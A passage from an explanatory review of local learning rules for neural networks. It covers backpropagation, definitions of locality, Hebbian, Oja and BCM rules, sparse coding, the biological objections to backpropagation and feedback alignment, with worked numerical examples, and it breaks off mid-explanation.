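# Local learning rules in neural networks: biological plausibility, accuracy and interpretability

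## Local learning rules and the two claims made for them

A local learning rule trains a neural network by changing each connection according to signals present at that connection or at the neuron it feeds. Almost all current AI systems instead learn by backpropagation, which computes every change from weights and errors elsewhere in the network. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, surveyed the main families of neural network and found that their designs have grown more varied while the largest systems still depend on backpropagation or close relatives of it. Interest in local rules is older than backpropagation and has continued despite its success, largely because of two claims: that local rules are closer to how brains learn, and that they make networks easier to understand.

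### Networks, weights and gradients

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Each neuron has a number called its activity, and each connection has a number called its weight. A connection multiplies the sending neuron's activity by the weight and passes the result to the receiving neuron. The receiving neuron adds up its inputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Neurons sit in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, the output layer holds the network's answer, and any layers in between are called hidden layers. Neuroscientists call the junction between two biological neurons a synapse, and writers on local rules often use that word for artificial connections too.

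Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The gradient for a given weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent lowers each weight slightly if its gradient is positive, raises it slightly if the gradient is negative, and repeats this over many examples. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradients.

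### Backpropagation through two weights

A simple example is a chain of one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with no nonlinear function. The input is 1, the first weight w1 is 0.5, the second weight w2 is 2, and the target is 2. The hidden activity is then 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The error, output minus target, is −1. The loss is half the square of the error.

Raising w2 by a small amount raises the output by 0.5 times that amount, because the hidden activity is 0.5. The gradient for w2 is therefore −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Both factors are present at the output neuron, because the hidden activity arrives along the connection and the error is the gap between the neuron's own activity and the target.

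Because the input is 1, a small increase in w1 raises the hidden activity by the same amount, and w2 then doubles the effect on the output. The gradient for w1 is −1 × 2 × 1 = −2. Subtracting one tenth of each gradient from its weight changes w1 to 0.7 and w2 to 2.05, which raises the output from 1 to 1.435.

The factor of 2 in the gradient for w1 is the value of w2, and no signal at the first connection carries it. Sending the output error back to that connection would not be enough. Suppose that w2 were −2 and the target 0:

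| | w2 = 2, target 2 | w2 = −2, target 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 |
| w1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden activity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output | 1 | −1 |
| Error | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient for w1 | −2 | +2 |

Both columns have the same input, first weight, hidden activity and error, but w1 has to rise in one and fall in the other.

Larger networks repeat the same calculation layer by layer. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which every neuron gets an error term and the gradient for a connection is the receiving neuron's error term times the sending neuron's activity. To find a hidden neuron's error term, the algorithm multiplies each error term in the next layer by the weight connecting the two neurons, adds the results and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden neuron's nonlinear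 function. It computes each error term once and reuses it for every connection into that neuron, so finding all the gradients takes about as much computation as one forward pass. Any rival method has to compete with that efficiency. Montanari and colleagues count the dependence on distant activities and weights among the reasons for doubting that brains work this way. Another is weight transport, the requirement that the backward path use exact copies of the forward weights.

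Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each connection contributed to a good or bad result. Backpropagation solves it for artificial networks, but Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* that how brains solve it is still unknown. In *A Theory of Local Learning*, Baldi and Sadowski (2015) illustrate how far a synapse can be from what it helps to control. If a synapse were magnified a million times, it would be the size of a fist, and the violin bow it helps to control would be 1,000 miles away.

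### Degrees of locality

Baldi and Sadowski asked theorists to state which variables count as local in any learning rule and what function combines them. Whether backpropagation is local depends on the choice of variables. Its update is the product of the sending neuron's activity and the receiving neuron's error term, so it is local if the error term counts as present at the receiving neuron. That still leaves open how the error term got there. Baldi and Sadowski also separated locality from the absence of supervision, since a rule that uses a target is local if the target is available at the neuron. Even without a target, a rule is nonlocal if it depends on activity far away in the network.

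A learning rule is local in the narrowest sense if it changes a synapse's weight using only the current weight and the activities of the two neurons the synapse connects. The simplest such rule multiplies the two activities. A somewhat wider sense also allows the rule to use any signal that reaches the receiving neuron, such as its summed input or feedback that arrives on a separate branch.

Some writers also count layer-level updates as local. Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrain*, a survey of training methods for networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, apply the term to updates computed at the level of the synapse, the neuron or the layer. A layer-level update can depend on neurons other than the two that a connection joins. *Error Broadcast and Decorrelation as a Potential Artificial and Natural Learning Mechanism* (2025) derives one update that normalises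 the power of a neuron's activity and depends only on those two neurons, and another that regulates the entropy of a whole layer and depends on every neuron in it. The paper acknowledges that the entropy update for the forward weights violates the requirements of biological plausibility, and a variant of the method uses sideways connections within the layer instead. Many later proposals nonetheless train with a layer-local objective, a goal computed within one layer with no error passed between layers.

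A rule may also be local except for a broadcast signal, which is a single number, such as a reward, sent to every connection. A three-factor rule combines the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron and a third signal, such as this broadcast. If the third signal differs between neurons according to what each contributes, it is a neuron-specific teaching signal, which neuroscientists call vectorized. The error terms of backpropagation are an example. A strictly local rule uses no error signal from the output or from later layers.

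Caviglia and colleagues distinguish spatial locality from temporal locality, which limits a rule to signals available at the current moment. Standard training adds up changes over a batch of examples before applying them. *Error Broadcast and Decorrelation* acknowledges that even its two-neuron update might look biologically implausible for batches larger than one, unless the sum represents a synapse integrating its changes over time.

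In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) define numbered degrees of locality. In their three-layer classification network, a degree-1 rule can use the inputs, weights and outputs of its own layer. Degree 2 adds those of the next layer, and degree 3 gives every layer access to everything between it and the output. They call degree 2 local, though not purely so. That is a generous use of the word, since a degree-2 rule for the first layer can contain the weights of the second, which is the information missing at w1 in the two-weight chain. Degree 1 is also less strict than it sounds, because some of the allowed terms change a weight by an amount that depends on the other neurons in the layer.

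### A formal definition

Because "local" is used in so many ways, calling a rule local may tell an experimenter very little. Bredenberg, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing locality for normative synaptic plasticity models*, made this complaint about the whole literature on biologically plausible learning. Some models assume a reward signal that is the same throughout the brain, while others assume one that differs by region. Some use the timing of individual spikes, and others use average firing rates. Readers often cannot tell which of these features the learning depends on and which result from an arbitrary choice of network, so a recording that fails to find one of them may not refute the learning rule.

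Their remedy starts by listing, for each synapse, a set S of variables that its update may use. The update is S-local if it depends directly only on variables in S. For a classical rule, S contains the two neurons' activities, and a reward-driven rule adds the reward. These lists are specific to a particular network, so they need rewriting if a modeller replaces a neuron treated as a single point with one that has several compartments.

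Bredenberg and colleagues therefore derive most of the list from the network itself. They treat the network, with some noise in its neurons, as a probability distribution p over all its activities and weights. A variable is available to a weight if the variable's probability, given the values of everything else, depends on that weight. An update that uses only such variables is p-local. In the two-weight chain, the input and the hidden activity are available to w1. The output is not, because w1 doesn't affect it once the hidden activity is fixed, and neither is w2. In a larger layered network, the variables available to a weight are the activities of the receiving neuron and the neurons that feed it, and the other weights onto the receiving neuron. Later layers and the other neurons in the receiving neuron's layer are not available, so a rule that uses the whole layer's activity is not p-local.

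Very few useful algorithms pass this test without extra signals. The final definition, Sp-locality, allows a p-local quantity plus a short, explicit list of such signals. Bredenberg and colleagues proved where 17 learning algorithms fall among these definitions and sorted nearly all existing models into four classes.

| Extra signal | Example | What an experiment could look for |
|---|---|---|
| None | Predictive coding, which reduces mismatches between predicted and actual activity | Synaptic change without reward, teaching signals or switches of mode |
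| One reward for all synapses | REINFORCE, which learns by trial and error | Synaptic change that depends on reward |
| One switch for the whole network | Wake-sleep, which alternates between activity driven by input and activity generated from within | Synaptic change that depends on the network's mode |
| An error for each neuron | Backpropagation and its approximations | Teaching signals that differ between neurons |

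REINFORCE uses a broadcast reward to make up for the missing value of w2. Noise pushes the hidden neuron's activity slightly above or below the level that its input would produce. The rule multiplies that deviation by the reward and by the sending neuron's activity. When the output is too low and w2 is positive, upward deviations tend to bring more reward, so w1 grows on average. If w2 is negative, upward deviations tend to bring less reward. The rule therefore needs many trials to pick up the sign of w2, which backpropagation uses directly in a single trial.

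The classification also helps experimenters choose what to measure. REINFORCE and wake-sleep use the same kinds of information from the sending and receiving neurons, so measuring those two neurons is a poor way to distinguish the rules. Experimenters can distinguish them better by testing whether synaptic change follows reward or a switch in the network's mode.

A model can pass the test and still be unrealistic, as Bredenberg and colleagues explain in an appendix. Most real neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, but a network that ignores this can still have p-local updates. Predictive coding has p-local updates, but the original algorithm needs symmetric connections. Any update is even p-local under a strange enough distribution. The definition is therefore meaningful only for a network that is already a credible model of neural tissue.

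### The pyramidal neuron and the biological claim

Many proposals for local learning are based on the pyramidal neuron, the principal excitatory neuron of the cortex. Several short branches, the basal dendrites, spread out from its pyramid-shaped cell body, and one long trunk rises from the body and divides into a tree of apical dendrites. According to *Local processors*, a review of dendrites and AI (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), the basal dendrites mainly receive sensory input on its way up through the brain, and the apical dendrites mainly receive feedback from other cortical and subcortical regions.

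This anatomy suggests how an error term might become available at a neuron, a question that Baldi and Sadowski's analysis leaves open. In the models that Hu and colleagues describe, the mismatch between feedback at the apical dendrites and input at the basal ones acts as a local error and changes the neuron's synapses. Because the two streams arrive at separate places, they need not interfere. However, anatomy alone cannot show that the feedback drives learning. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, note that apical input also modulates perception, which it could do without changing any synapses.

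The weaker form of the biological claim is that a synapse can use only signals that physically reach it, which is hard to dispute. The stronger form is that a particular rule describes what synapses in a particular circuit do, and showing that the rule is local is far from enough to establish this. Caviglia and colleagues present locality as a constraint on algorithms, without implying strict biological realism. It appeals to them partly because chips that store and process information in the same place handle long-range error signals badly.

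### Four things one might understand

Writers often move directly from the biological claim to the claim about understanding. In *What should a neuron aim for?*, Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) write that physical limits on communication force biological neurons to learn from local information, and that these same limits allow one to interpret a neuron's computation locally, "at least in principle". The qualification is needed because a local rule restricts which signals can change a weight, but what the neuron comes to respond to also depends on the data and on what the neurons before it have learned. Whether a network is easier to understand also depends on which part of it one has in mind.

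Perin and colleagues call a learning rule "interpretable" if a person can understand the formula by which it changes weights. Earlier attempts to discover rules automatically typically trained a small auxiliary network to produce the weight changes, which left no equation to read. Perin and colleagues instead build each layer's loss as a weighted sum of simple products of activities and weights. In their digit-classification test, the two largest terms for the final layer both reward agreement between the network's output and the correct label.

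One may understand what a neuron's learning is meant to achieve. Makkeh and colleagues give each neuron an explicit goal, specifying the information its output should share with its different inputs. They argue that this kind of description emphasizes the learning process over the resulting representation, and that it can carry over from one dataset to another.

A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or group of neurons responds to. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are common in trained networks, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes them to networks encoding many features in overlapping patterns of activity.

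One can understand a network's computation, meaning how the whole network gets from input to answer. Researchers often describe this with circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines circuits as parts of a network's computational graph, where the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Backpropagation has a one-line rule and a goal chosen by its designers, yet the networks it trains are hard to interpret. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that this is because training fills millions of weights with information about the world, most of which does not compress. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but they don't contain what it learns. Similarly, three rules are enough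 for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a comparable list for Go. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, networks trained with local rules face the same obstacle, since recognising the same objects requires storing much the same information. They do allow that brains may have properties, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks.

In a small example of the gap between readable rules and readable features, Perin and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct its input, and their readable rules produced weights similar in structure to those from backpropagation. A readable goal leaves a similar gap, because a neuron whose goal is to pass on the information its input shares with the correct label may end up responding to any of many patterns of ink. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* warns that even knowing what a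 network represents at one point does not necessarily show how later layers transform it.

Local learning may not be enough to make a network understandable. If the biological claim is right, brains learn by local rules, yet *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) observes that they are hardly interpretable in the sense that applies to artificial models. The paper adds that doctors can target particular regions of the brain to change a patient's behaviour, and it treats such control as a weaker but more attainable aim than full understanding. This control is possible because particular functions are located in particular regions, which is a separate matter from whether synapses learn from local signals.

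## 1949 to the 1990s: rules whose result can be worked out for each neuron

Theorists have proved what a neuron learns to respond to under some of the earliest local rules. These proofs are the best evidence that local learning can make a network easier to understand. The rules are strictly local and need no targets, although some use signals from other neurons in the same layer.

### Hebb's proposal and the Hopfield network

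In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, "some growth process or metabolic change takes place in one or both cells" that makes the first cell better at firing the second. Hebb called this a bald assumption and acknowledged that others had made it before. He guessed that the change happens because the points of contact between the cells grow, but he had no direct evidence for this.

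Hebb wanted to explain how brain activity can outlast the stimulus that caused it. He proposed that cells that are often active together become linked into a "cell assembly", in which activity could circulate for perhaps half a second or a second. He thought a perception corresponded to a loose group of this kind. The assembly would contain many alternative pathways, so it could survive the loss of some of them, and not all of its cells had to be active each time.

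Later theorists turned Hebb's proposal into an equation in which the change in a weight is a small learning rate times the sending neuron's activity times the receiving neuron's activity. The equation leaves out Hebb's requirement that the sending neuron help fire the receiving one, so the weight changes whenever both are active.

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used such products to store memories. Every neuron in a Hopfield network connects to every other, each activity is +1 or −1, and a pattern is one setting of all the activities. To store a pattern, the rule adds the product of each pair of neurons' activities to the weight between them. Storing (1, 1, −1) in a network of three neurons gives a weight of 1 between the first two neurons and −1 between each of them and the third. If the network then starts from a damaged copy, (1, −1, −1), the second neuron receives 1 × 1 + (−1) ×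 (−1) = 2. This input is positive, so the neuron switches to +1 and restores the pattern.

The network settles reliably because the weight between any two neurons is the same in both directions. Montanari and colleagues explain this with an energy function, which is calculated by multiplying each weight by the activities of the two neurons it connects, adding up the results and reversing the sign. No update can raise this energy, and the stored patterns lie at its low points. However, the split between excitatory and inhibitory neurons in real brains makes the weights asymmetric, and an asymmetric network may have no energy function.

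Stored patterns also interfere with one another. In a network of 1,000 neurons with 140 random patterns, the pattern being recalled pushes each neuron in the right direction with a strength of about 1,000. The other 139 patterns add a random push with a standard deviation of about 370, which flips roughly 4 of the 1,000 neurons. Above a load of about 14 patterns per 100 neurons, these errors multiply and recall fails. If every pattern must be recalled without a single error, a network of N neurons can store at most N/(4 log N) patterns, or about 36 for 1,000 neurons. The energy also has low points that match no stored pattern.

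Anyone who knows the patterns stored in the original Hopfield network can calculate every weight without running the network. The individual neurons are still uninformative, because each one takes part in every pattern. Montanari and colleagues describe later versions with steeper energy functions that store far more patterns, and researchers have since trained Hopfield-type memories by giving each neuron a goal defined in terms of information.

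### Why plain Hebbian weights grow without limit

Hopfield's weights stay finite because the patterns fix the activities during storage, and each pattern is stored once. Under the plain rule, weights can grow without limit if a neuron's activity depends on the weights being changed. Let x be the list of inputs to a neuron, w the list of its weights, and y its activity, the sum of each input times its weight. The plain rule adds rate × y × x to w. If w = (1, 0), x = (2, 1) and the rate is 0.1, then y = 2 and the new weights are (1.4, 0.2). The same input now produces an activity of 3, which rises to 4.5 after a second update and to more than 6,600 after twenty.

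Varying the inputs does not stop w from growing. Its squared length increases at every step by 2 × rate × y² plus another term that cannot be negative. Any input that produces a response, positive or negative, therefore lengthens w, even though individual weights can decrease.

### Oja's rule

One remedy is to divide all the weights by the length of w after each step, so that the length stays at 1. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, justified this physiologically by supposing that synapses compete for a limited resource, such as receptor molecules. The division looks nonlocal, since each weight's new value depends on all the other weights, but Oja showed that for small learning rates it reduces to a simpler rule.

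If w has length 1, the Hebbian step increases its length to about 1 + rate × y². Dividing by that is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − rate × y². Multiplying out and dropping terms in the square of the rate gives

change in w = rate × y(x − yw).

Each weight's update now depends only on its own input, its current value and the neuron's activity, y; the other weights affect it only through y. The added term, −y²w, is a form of forgetting that grows stronger as the neuron's response increases. In the example above, x − yw = (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1), so the change is 0.1 × 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.2) and the new weights are (1, 0.2). The first weight stays at 1, whereas the plain rule raised it to 1.4.

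To find where the weights end up, Oja averaged the rule over the inputs. Let C be the table of average products of every pair of inputs, which is the covariance matrix if the inputs average zero. The average change in w is then proportional to

Cw − (w·Cw)w,

where w·Cw is the average of y². The change is zero only if Cw points along w, which makes w an eigenvector of C, meaning a direction that C stretches without turning. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue. Apart from w = 0, these resting points all have length 1.

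Only one of the directions is stable, that of the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. Oja's analysis shows that when w is written as a mixture of the eigenvectors, the amount of any other eigenvector shrinks exponentially relative to the amount of this one, at a speed set by the difference between their eigenvalues. The weights therefore settle in this direction. For inputs that average zero, the neuron's output is then the first principal component, the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most for weights of length 1.

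Suppose two inputs have the covariance matrix [[3, 1], [1, 3]], so each has a variance of 3 and they tend to rise and fall together. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the eigenvalues are 4 and 2. The weights end at (0.71, 0.71) or (−0.71, −0.71), depending on which side they start from. If they start at (1, 0), they end at (0.71, 0.71). The output then has a variance of 4, compared with 3 for either input alone.

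The theorem assumes that the statistics of the inputs do not change over time, the largest eigenvalue is unique, and the learning rate falls gradually towards zero. With a small constant rate, the weights keep fluctuating near the end point. The result is easy to recognise in one of Oja's examples, where every input is the same fixed pattern plus random noise of equal strength on each connection. The weights converge to the pattern, and the neuron becomes a template for it.

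### The sliding threshold

A neuron in the visual cortex may respond strongly to an edge at one angle and hardly at all to others. *Theory for the Development of Neuron Selectivity* (Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro, 1982) proposed a rule to explain how this selectivity develops, now known as the BCM rule. If the neuron's response to a pattern is above a threshold, the weights from the active inputs increase. If the response is positive but below the threshold, those weights decrease. With a fixed threshold, all the responses could fall below it and decay to zero. The threshold therefore depends on the neuron's average activity and rises faster than that average.

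Suppose the threshold is the square of the neuron's average response, and the neuron receives two patterns equally often, with no active inputs in common. If it responds to both with a strength of 1, the average and the threshold are both 1, and nothing changes. But if chance moves the responses to 1.1 and 0.9, the average is still 1, so the stronger response grows and the weaker one shrinks. The changes stop when the responses reach 4 and 0. The average is then 2 and the threshold is 4, and a response equal to the threshold or to zero causes no change.

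Bienenstock and colleagues proved that with two patterns, the neuron almost always ends up responding to exactly one of them, even if they overlap heavily. Which one depends on the starting weights and the random order of the patterns. They proved the same for any number of patterns that overlap little or not at all. They could not prove the general case, but in their simulations the neuron also became highly selective when the patterns overlapped heavily. This is close to a proof that a neuron will be monosemantic, but the patterns are whole inputs, whereas a feature can appear in many different inputs.

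The rule is local, although it requires the neuron to keep a running record of its own activity. It also needs inhibition. In a simulated neuron that had become selective, setting all the negative weights to zero cut its selectivity from 0.81 to 0.55, out of a maximum of 1. The theory predicted that in animals raised seeing edges at only one angle, cells would prefer that angle but be less selective than normal. Bienenstock and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment on kittens.

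### Making the neurons in a layer differ

If all the neurons in a layer follow Oja's rule on the same inputs, they learn the same component. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón, 2025) describes this as the usual result when Hebbian neurons don't compete. In a simple form of competition, only the most active neuron changes its weights.

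Another solution is to extend Oja's rule to the whole layer. In the single-neuron rule, yw is the neuron's reconstruction of the input, and x − yw is the part left unexplained. A layer can instead subtract the reconstructions of all its neurons from the input. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) use such a rule in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* and call it strictly local, but each update depends on the sending neuron's connections to every other neuron in the layer, and those signals are not present at the connection or at the neuron it feeds. Sanger's rule of 1989, which assigns a different principal component to each neuron in order, has a similar problem, and Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón left it out of their model for that reason.

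Peter Foldiak's network of 1990 avoids the problem by adding inhibitory connections within the layer. As Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, describe it, the forward connections are Hebbian and the sideways ones are anti-Hebbian, which means that inhibition between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. Each neuron also adjusts its own threshold. The activities are 0 or 1, and the designer chooses a target p for how often each neuron should be active. The changes are:

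- forward weight: rate × y(x − weight), where y is the receiving neuron's activity and x the input on that connection
- sideways weight: −rate × (product of the two activities − p²)
- threshold: rate × (activity − p)

A neuron's threshold stops changing on average when the neuron is active a fraction p of the time. The sideways weight between two neurons stops changing on average when both are active together a fraction p² of the time, which is how often that would happen if they were independent. If p is 1/8, that is once in 64 images.

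Foldiak tested the network on images of 8 × 8 pixels in which each of the 16 possible horizontal and vertical lines appeared with a probability of 1/8. The layer had 16 neurons, and each came to respond to one line. These features are readable, but the equations do not guarantee them. The equations fix how often each neuron is active and how often each pair is active together, and many other sets of features could meet the same conditions.

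The result is a sparse code, in which only a few neurons are strongly active for any one input. Foldiak and Endres present sparse codes as a compromise between using one neuron per item and using a dense code, in which about half the neurons are active. With one neuron per item, 100 neurons can represent only 100 items. If any five can be active at once, there are about 75 million combinations, and decoding still requires looking at only a few active neurons. A dense code has a far larger capacity but is hard to decode.

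In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field made sparseness an explicit objective. Their loss adds the error in reconstructing an image to a penalty on the neurons' activities. The penalty discourages the dense codes that the reconstruction error alone would allow, while the reconstruction error prevents all the neurons from becoming inactive. For each image, the algorithm first finds the activities that minimise the loss. It then changes each neuron's weights by rate × activity × the part of the image still unexplained. This is the layer version of Oja's update with a different way of choosing the activities.

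On photographs of natural scenes, the learned features were short edges at particular positions, angles and scales, similar to the stimuli that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to most strongly. The match was imperfect, and a later version that limited the number of active neurons reproduced a wider range of the measured cells. Unlike these edges, principal components of small image patches usually spread over the whole patch, so a result that can be proved may be harder to recognise than a feature found by experiment. Nobody derived the edges from the equations alone, because they also depend on the statistics of natural images.

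### Deriving the rules from an objective

For most of these rules, theorists started with a plausible change in a synapse and then worked out its consequences. From 2014 on, Cengiz Pehlevan, Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues instead started with an objective and derived the synaptic changes from it. Their objective, similarity matching, is for two outputs to be as similar to each other as the inputs that produced them. They measure the similarity of two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The loss is the squared difference between input similarity and output similarity, summed over all pairs of examples.

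This loss contains no weights. Expanding the square shows that a network can choose the output for a new input using only two tables of running totals, without comparing the input with every earlier example. One table holds the products of each output with each input and acts as the forward weights. The other holds the products of each pair of outputs and acts as inhibitory weights within the layer. Each weight changes according to the activities of the two neurons it connects, so the forward connections are Hebbian and the inhibitory ones anti-Hebbian. With a single output neuron, the forward update is Oja's rule with a learning rate that decreases over time.

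Earlier designers had assumed that Hebbian excitation and anti-Hebbian inhibition belong together, and similarity matching explains why. When it is applied to a linear layer, the k output neurons jointly carry the first k principal components. But a rotation that mixes all the outputs leaves their similarities unchanged, so the objective does not determine which mixture of components each neuron carries. If the outputs cannot be negative, much of this freedom disappears, and the neurons can pick out clusters or sparse features.

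### How far the predictions reach

Given the covariance of a neuron's inputs, Oja's theorem lets one calculate what the neuron will compute before training it, and explain why. This goes further than being able to read the neuron's learning rule or goal. One cannot do the same for a hidden neuron in a deep network trained by backpropagation, because what it ends up computing depends on the weights before and after it, which are all changing too.

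Much of this predictability comes from linearity and a simple objective, not from locality. In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik analysed a linear network that reproduces its input through a narrow hidden layer and is usually trained by backpropagation rather than a local rule. They proved that its loss has no local minima other than the global minimum, and that the best solution carries the same leading principal components. A local rule does make the analysis easier, because the average change in the weights of Oja's neuron depends only on those weights and the statistics of its inputs.

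The same simplicity makes stacking linear layers pointless. Suppose two neurons in the first layer have learned the two principal components in the earlier example. Their outputs are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 2. A neuron in the next layer that follows Oja's rule will put all its weight on the output with variance 4, so it will just copy that output.

Nonlinear layers can compute something new, but the theorems no longer describe the whole stack. The proofs by Oja and by Bienenstock and colleagues both assume that the statistics of the inputs stay fixed, but the second layer's input statistics keep changing while the first layer learns. Once the first layer has settled, one can measure its outputs and apply the theorem to the next layer, but this prediction requires training part of the network first.

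A more serious problem is that the feature with the largest variance may be useless for the task. Suppose the inputs with covariance [[3, 1], [1, 3]] are normally distributed, and the correct answer depends on whether the first input is larger than the second. Oja's neuron computes a multiple of their sum, which is statistically independent of their difference, so a later layer that receives only this neuron's output can do no better than chance. Backpropagation would send back an error that moves the weights towards (0.71, −0.71). Oja's rule uses no such signal, so the neuron learns the sum whatever the task is.

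A wide first layer can reduce this risk by keeping many features, but it needs more neurons. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón report that networks with highly selective, competing Hebbian neurons have generally lost accuracy with each added layer, although newer designs have narrowed the gap with backpropagation. Inoue and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their Hebbian networks features that pretrained networks had extracted from video and sound. For a given amount of information about the correct answer, the Hebbian layers generally retained less information about the input than comparable sparse networks trained by backpropagation, but they were not consistently more accurate. Because the early processing was fixed, the experiment did not test whether the Hebbian rule could have learned it.

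## 1986 to 2020: the biological case against backpropagation and the first substitutes

Backpropagation gives every hidden neuron a signal about the task, which Oja's rule does not. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden neurons to respond to useful features. Within three years, critics were arguing that a brain could not deliver the signal it requires. Most later substitutes still send some signal back from the output and change only how it reaches the hidden neurons. They are therefore not strictly local, though many are local in the wider sense that a synapse uses only information that reaches its own neuron.

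### The objections

Weight transport, the need for exact copies of the forward weights, has been the hardest objection to answer. Stephen Grossberg named the problem in 1987, and Rumelhart himself, writing with David Zipser, called it a major one. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, pointed out that backpropagation, taken literally, needs information to travel rapidly back along each neuron's axon (its output fibre) from all the synapses at the far end.

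Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, note that substances move back along axons orders of magnitude more slowly than neural activity travels forward. A separate set of feedback connections could carry the errors fast enough, but their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, add that two-way connections between cortical neurons are more common than chance would predict but not always present. In 2024, *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* still described weight transport as a significant limitation, while treating several other objections as at least partly answered.

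Backpropagation also requires each hidden neuron's error term, which can be positive or negative, to stay separate from the activity that the neuron sends forward. A biological neuron has one output, and its firing rate cannot fall below zero. This objection has weakened because theorists have found several ways a brain could represent the error. A neuron that always fires at some baseline rate can signal a positive error by speeding up and a negative one by slowing down. Lillicrap and colleagues compare this to the climbing fibres of the cerebellum, where faster firing weakens certain synapses and slower firing strengthens them. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, point out that partly independent dendrites would let one neuron hold both an activity and an error. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the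 brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, instead assign the errors to separate neurons. Only recordings can show whether the brain uses any of these mechanisms.

A third objection is that standard training alternates between two modes. The network first computes its output, then pauses while a different calculation passes errors backward. Brains have no obvious switch between such modes. The objection applies to particular algorithms, not to error-driven learning in general. Lillicrap and colleagues trained a network whose forward and feedback pathways ran at the same time without pauses, and the model by Max and colleagues learns continuously. Errors from the output still arrive after a delay, and *Deep Supervised Learning Using Local Errors* notes that a network waiting for them has to preserve its state until then.

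Delay is a much bigger problem for sequences. In a recurrent network, connections form loops, so a neuron's activity now can affect the output many steps later. The standard method, backpropagation through time, makes a virtual copy of the network for every time step and sends errors backward through the copies, which requires storing every intermediate state. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, conclude that the brain is very unlikely to use this method. Marblestone and colleagues agree that the copying looks implausible, but they question how often the brain has to assign credit across time. If a past event is still in memory, the network only has to learn to retrieve it when needed.

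Some other objections have turned out to be less serious. Backpropagation needs the slope of each neuron's response, and a neuron that either fires or stays silent has no useful slope, but a smooth approximation of that response works well in practice. Marblestone and colleagues think the split between excitatory and inhibitory neurons is unlikely to limit what a network can learn. The brain also does not need an external teacher to supply the correct outputs. Lillicrap and colleagues observe that errors can come from mismatches between what an animal expected and what it perceived, or between an intended movement and the actual one.

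### The cost of a single broadcast signal

REINFORCE and other rules that broadcast a single reward avoid weight transport and signed errors for each neuron, but their gradient estimates are noisy. If all the weights vary at random at once, the effect of any one weight on the reward is hard to separate from the effects of the others. Marblestone and colleagues explain that the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the number of synapses. If the activities vary instead of the weights, it grows with the number of neurons. A network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 794,000 weights but only 1,010 hidden and output neurons, so varying the activities gives a far less noisy estimate. Backpropagation is still much better, because its gradient for a given example has no such noise, however large the network.

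In a small test, Lillicrap and colleagues trained a network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 10 outputs to compute a linear function. Backpropagation quickly brought the loss close to zero, while even a fast version of this kind of reward learning reduced it slowly. Training only the output weights hardly reduced the loss. Because of results like these, later designers wanted a neuron-specific teaching signal, even an inaccurate one.

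### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the signal can start out random. Their method, feedback alignment, works as follows:

1. Run the network forward and find the error of each output neuron.
2. For each hidden neuron, multiply the output errors by fixed random feedback weights and add the results.
3. Multiply this sum by the slope of the hidden neuron's nonlinear function and by the sending neuron's activity. Use the product in place of the gradient for that connection.
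4. Change the output weights exactly as backpropagation does.

The third step is a three-factor rule. The only difference from backpropagation is in the second step, where backpropagation would use the forward weights.

In the two-weight chain, w1 is 0.5, w2 is 2, the output is 1 and the target is 2. If the feedback weight is fixed at −0.7, the stand-in gradient for w1 is −1 × −0.7 × 1 = 0.7, whereas the true gradient is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 falls to 0.43 when it should have risen, and w2 rises to 2.05. The output drops from 1 to 0.88, further from the target.

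With much smaller steps, the weights follow a smooth path:

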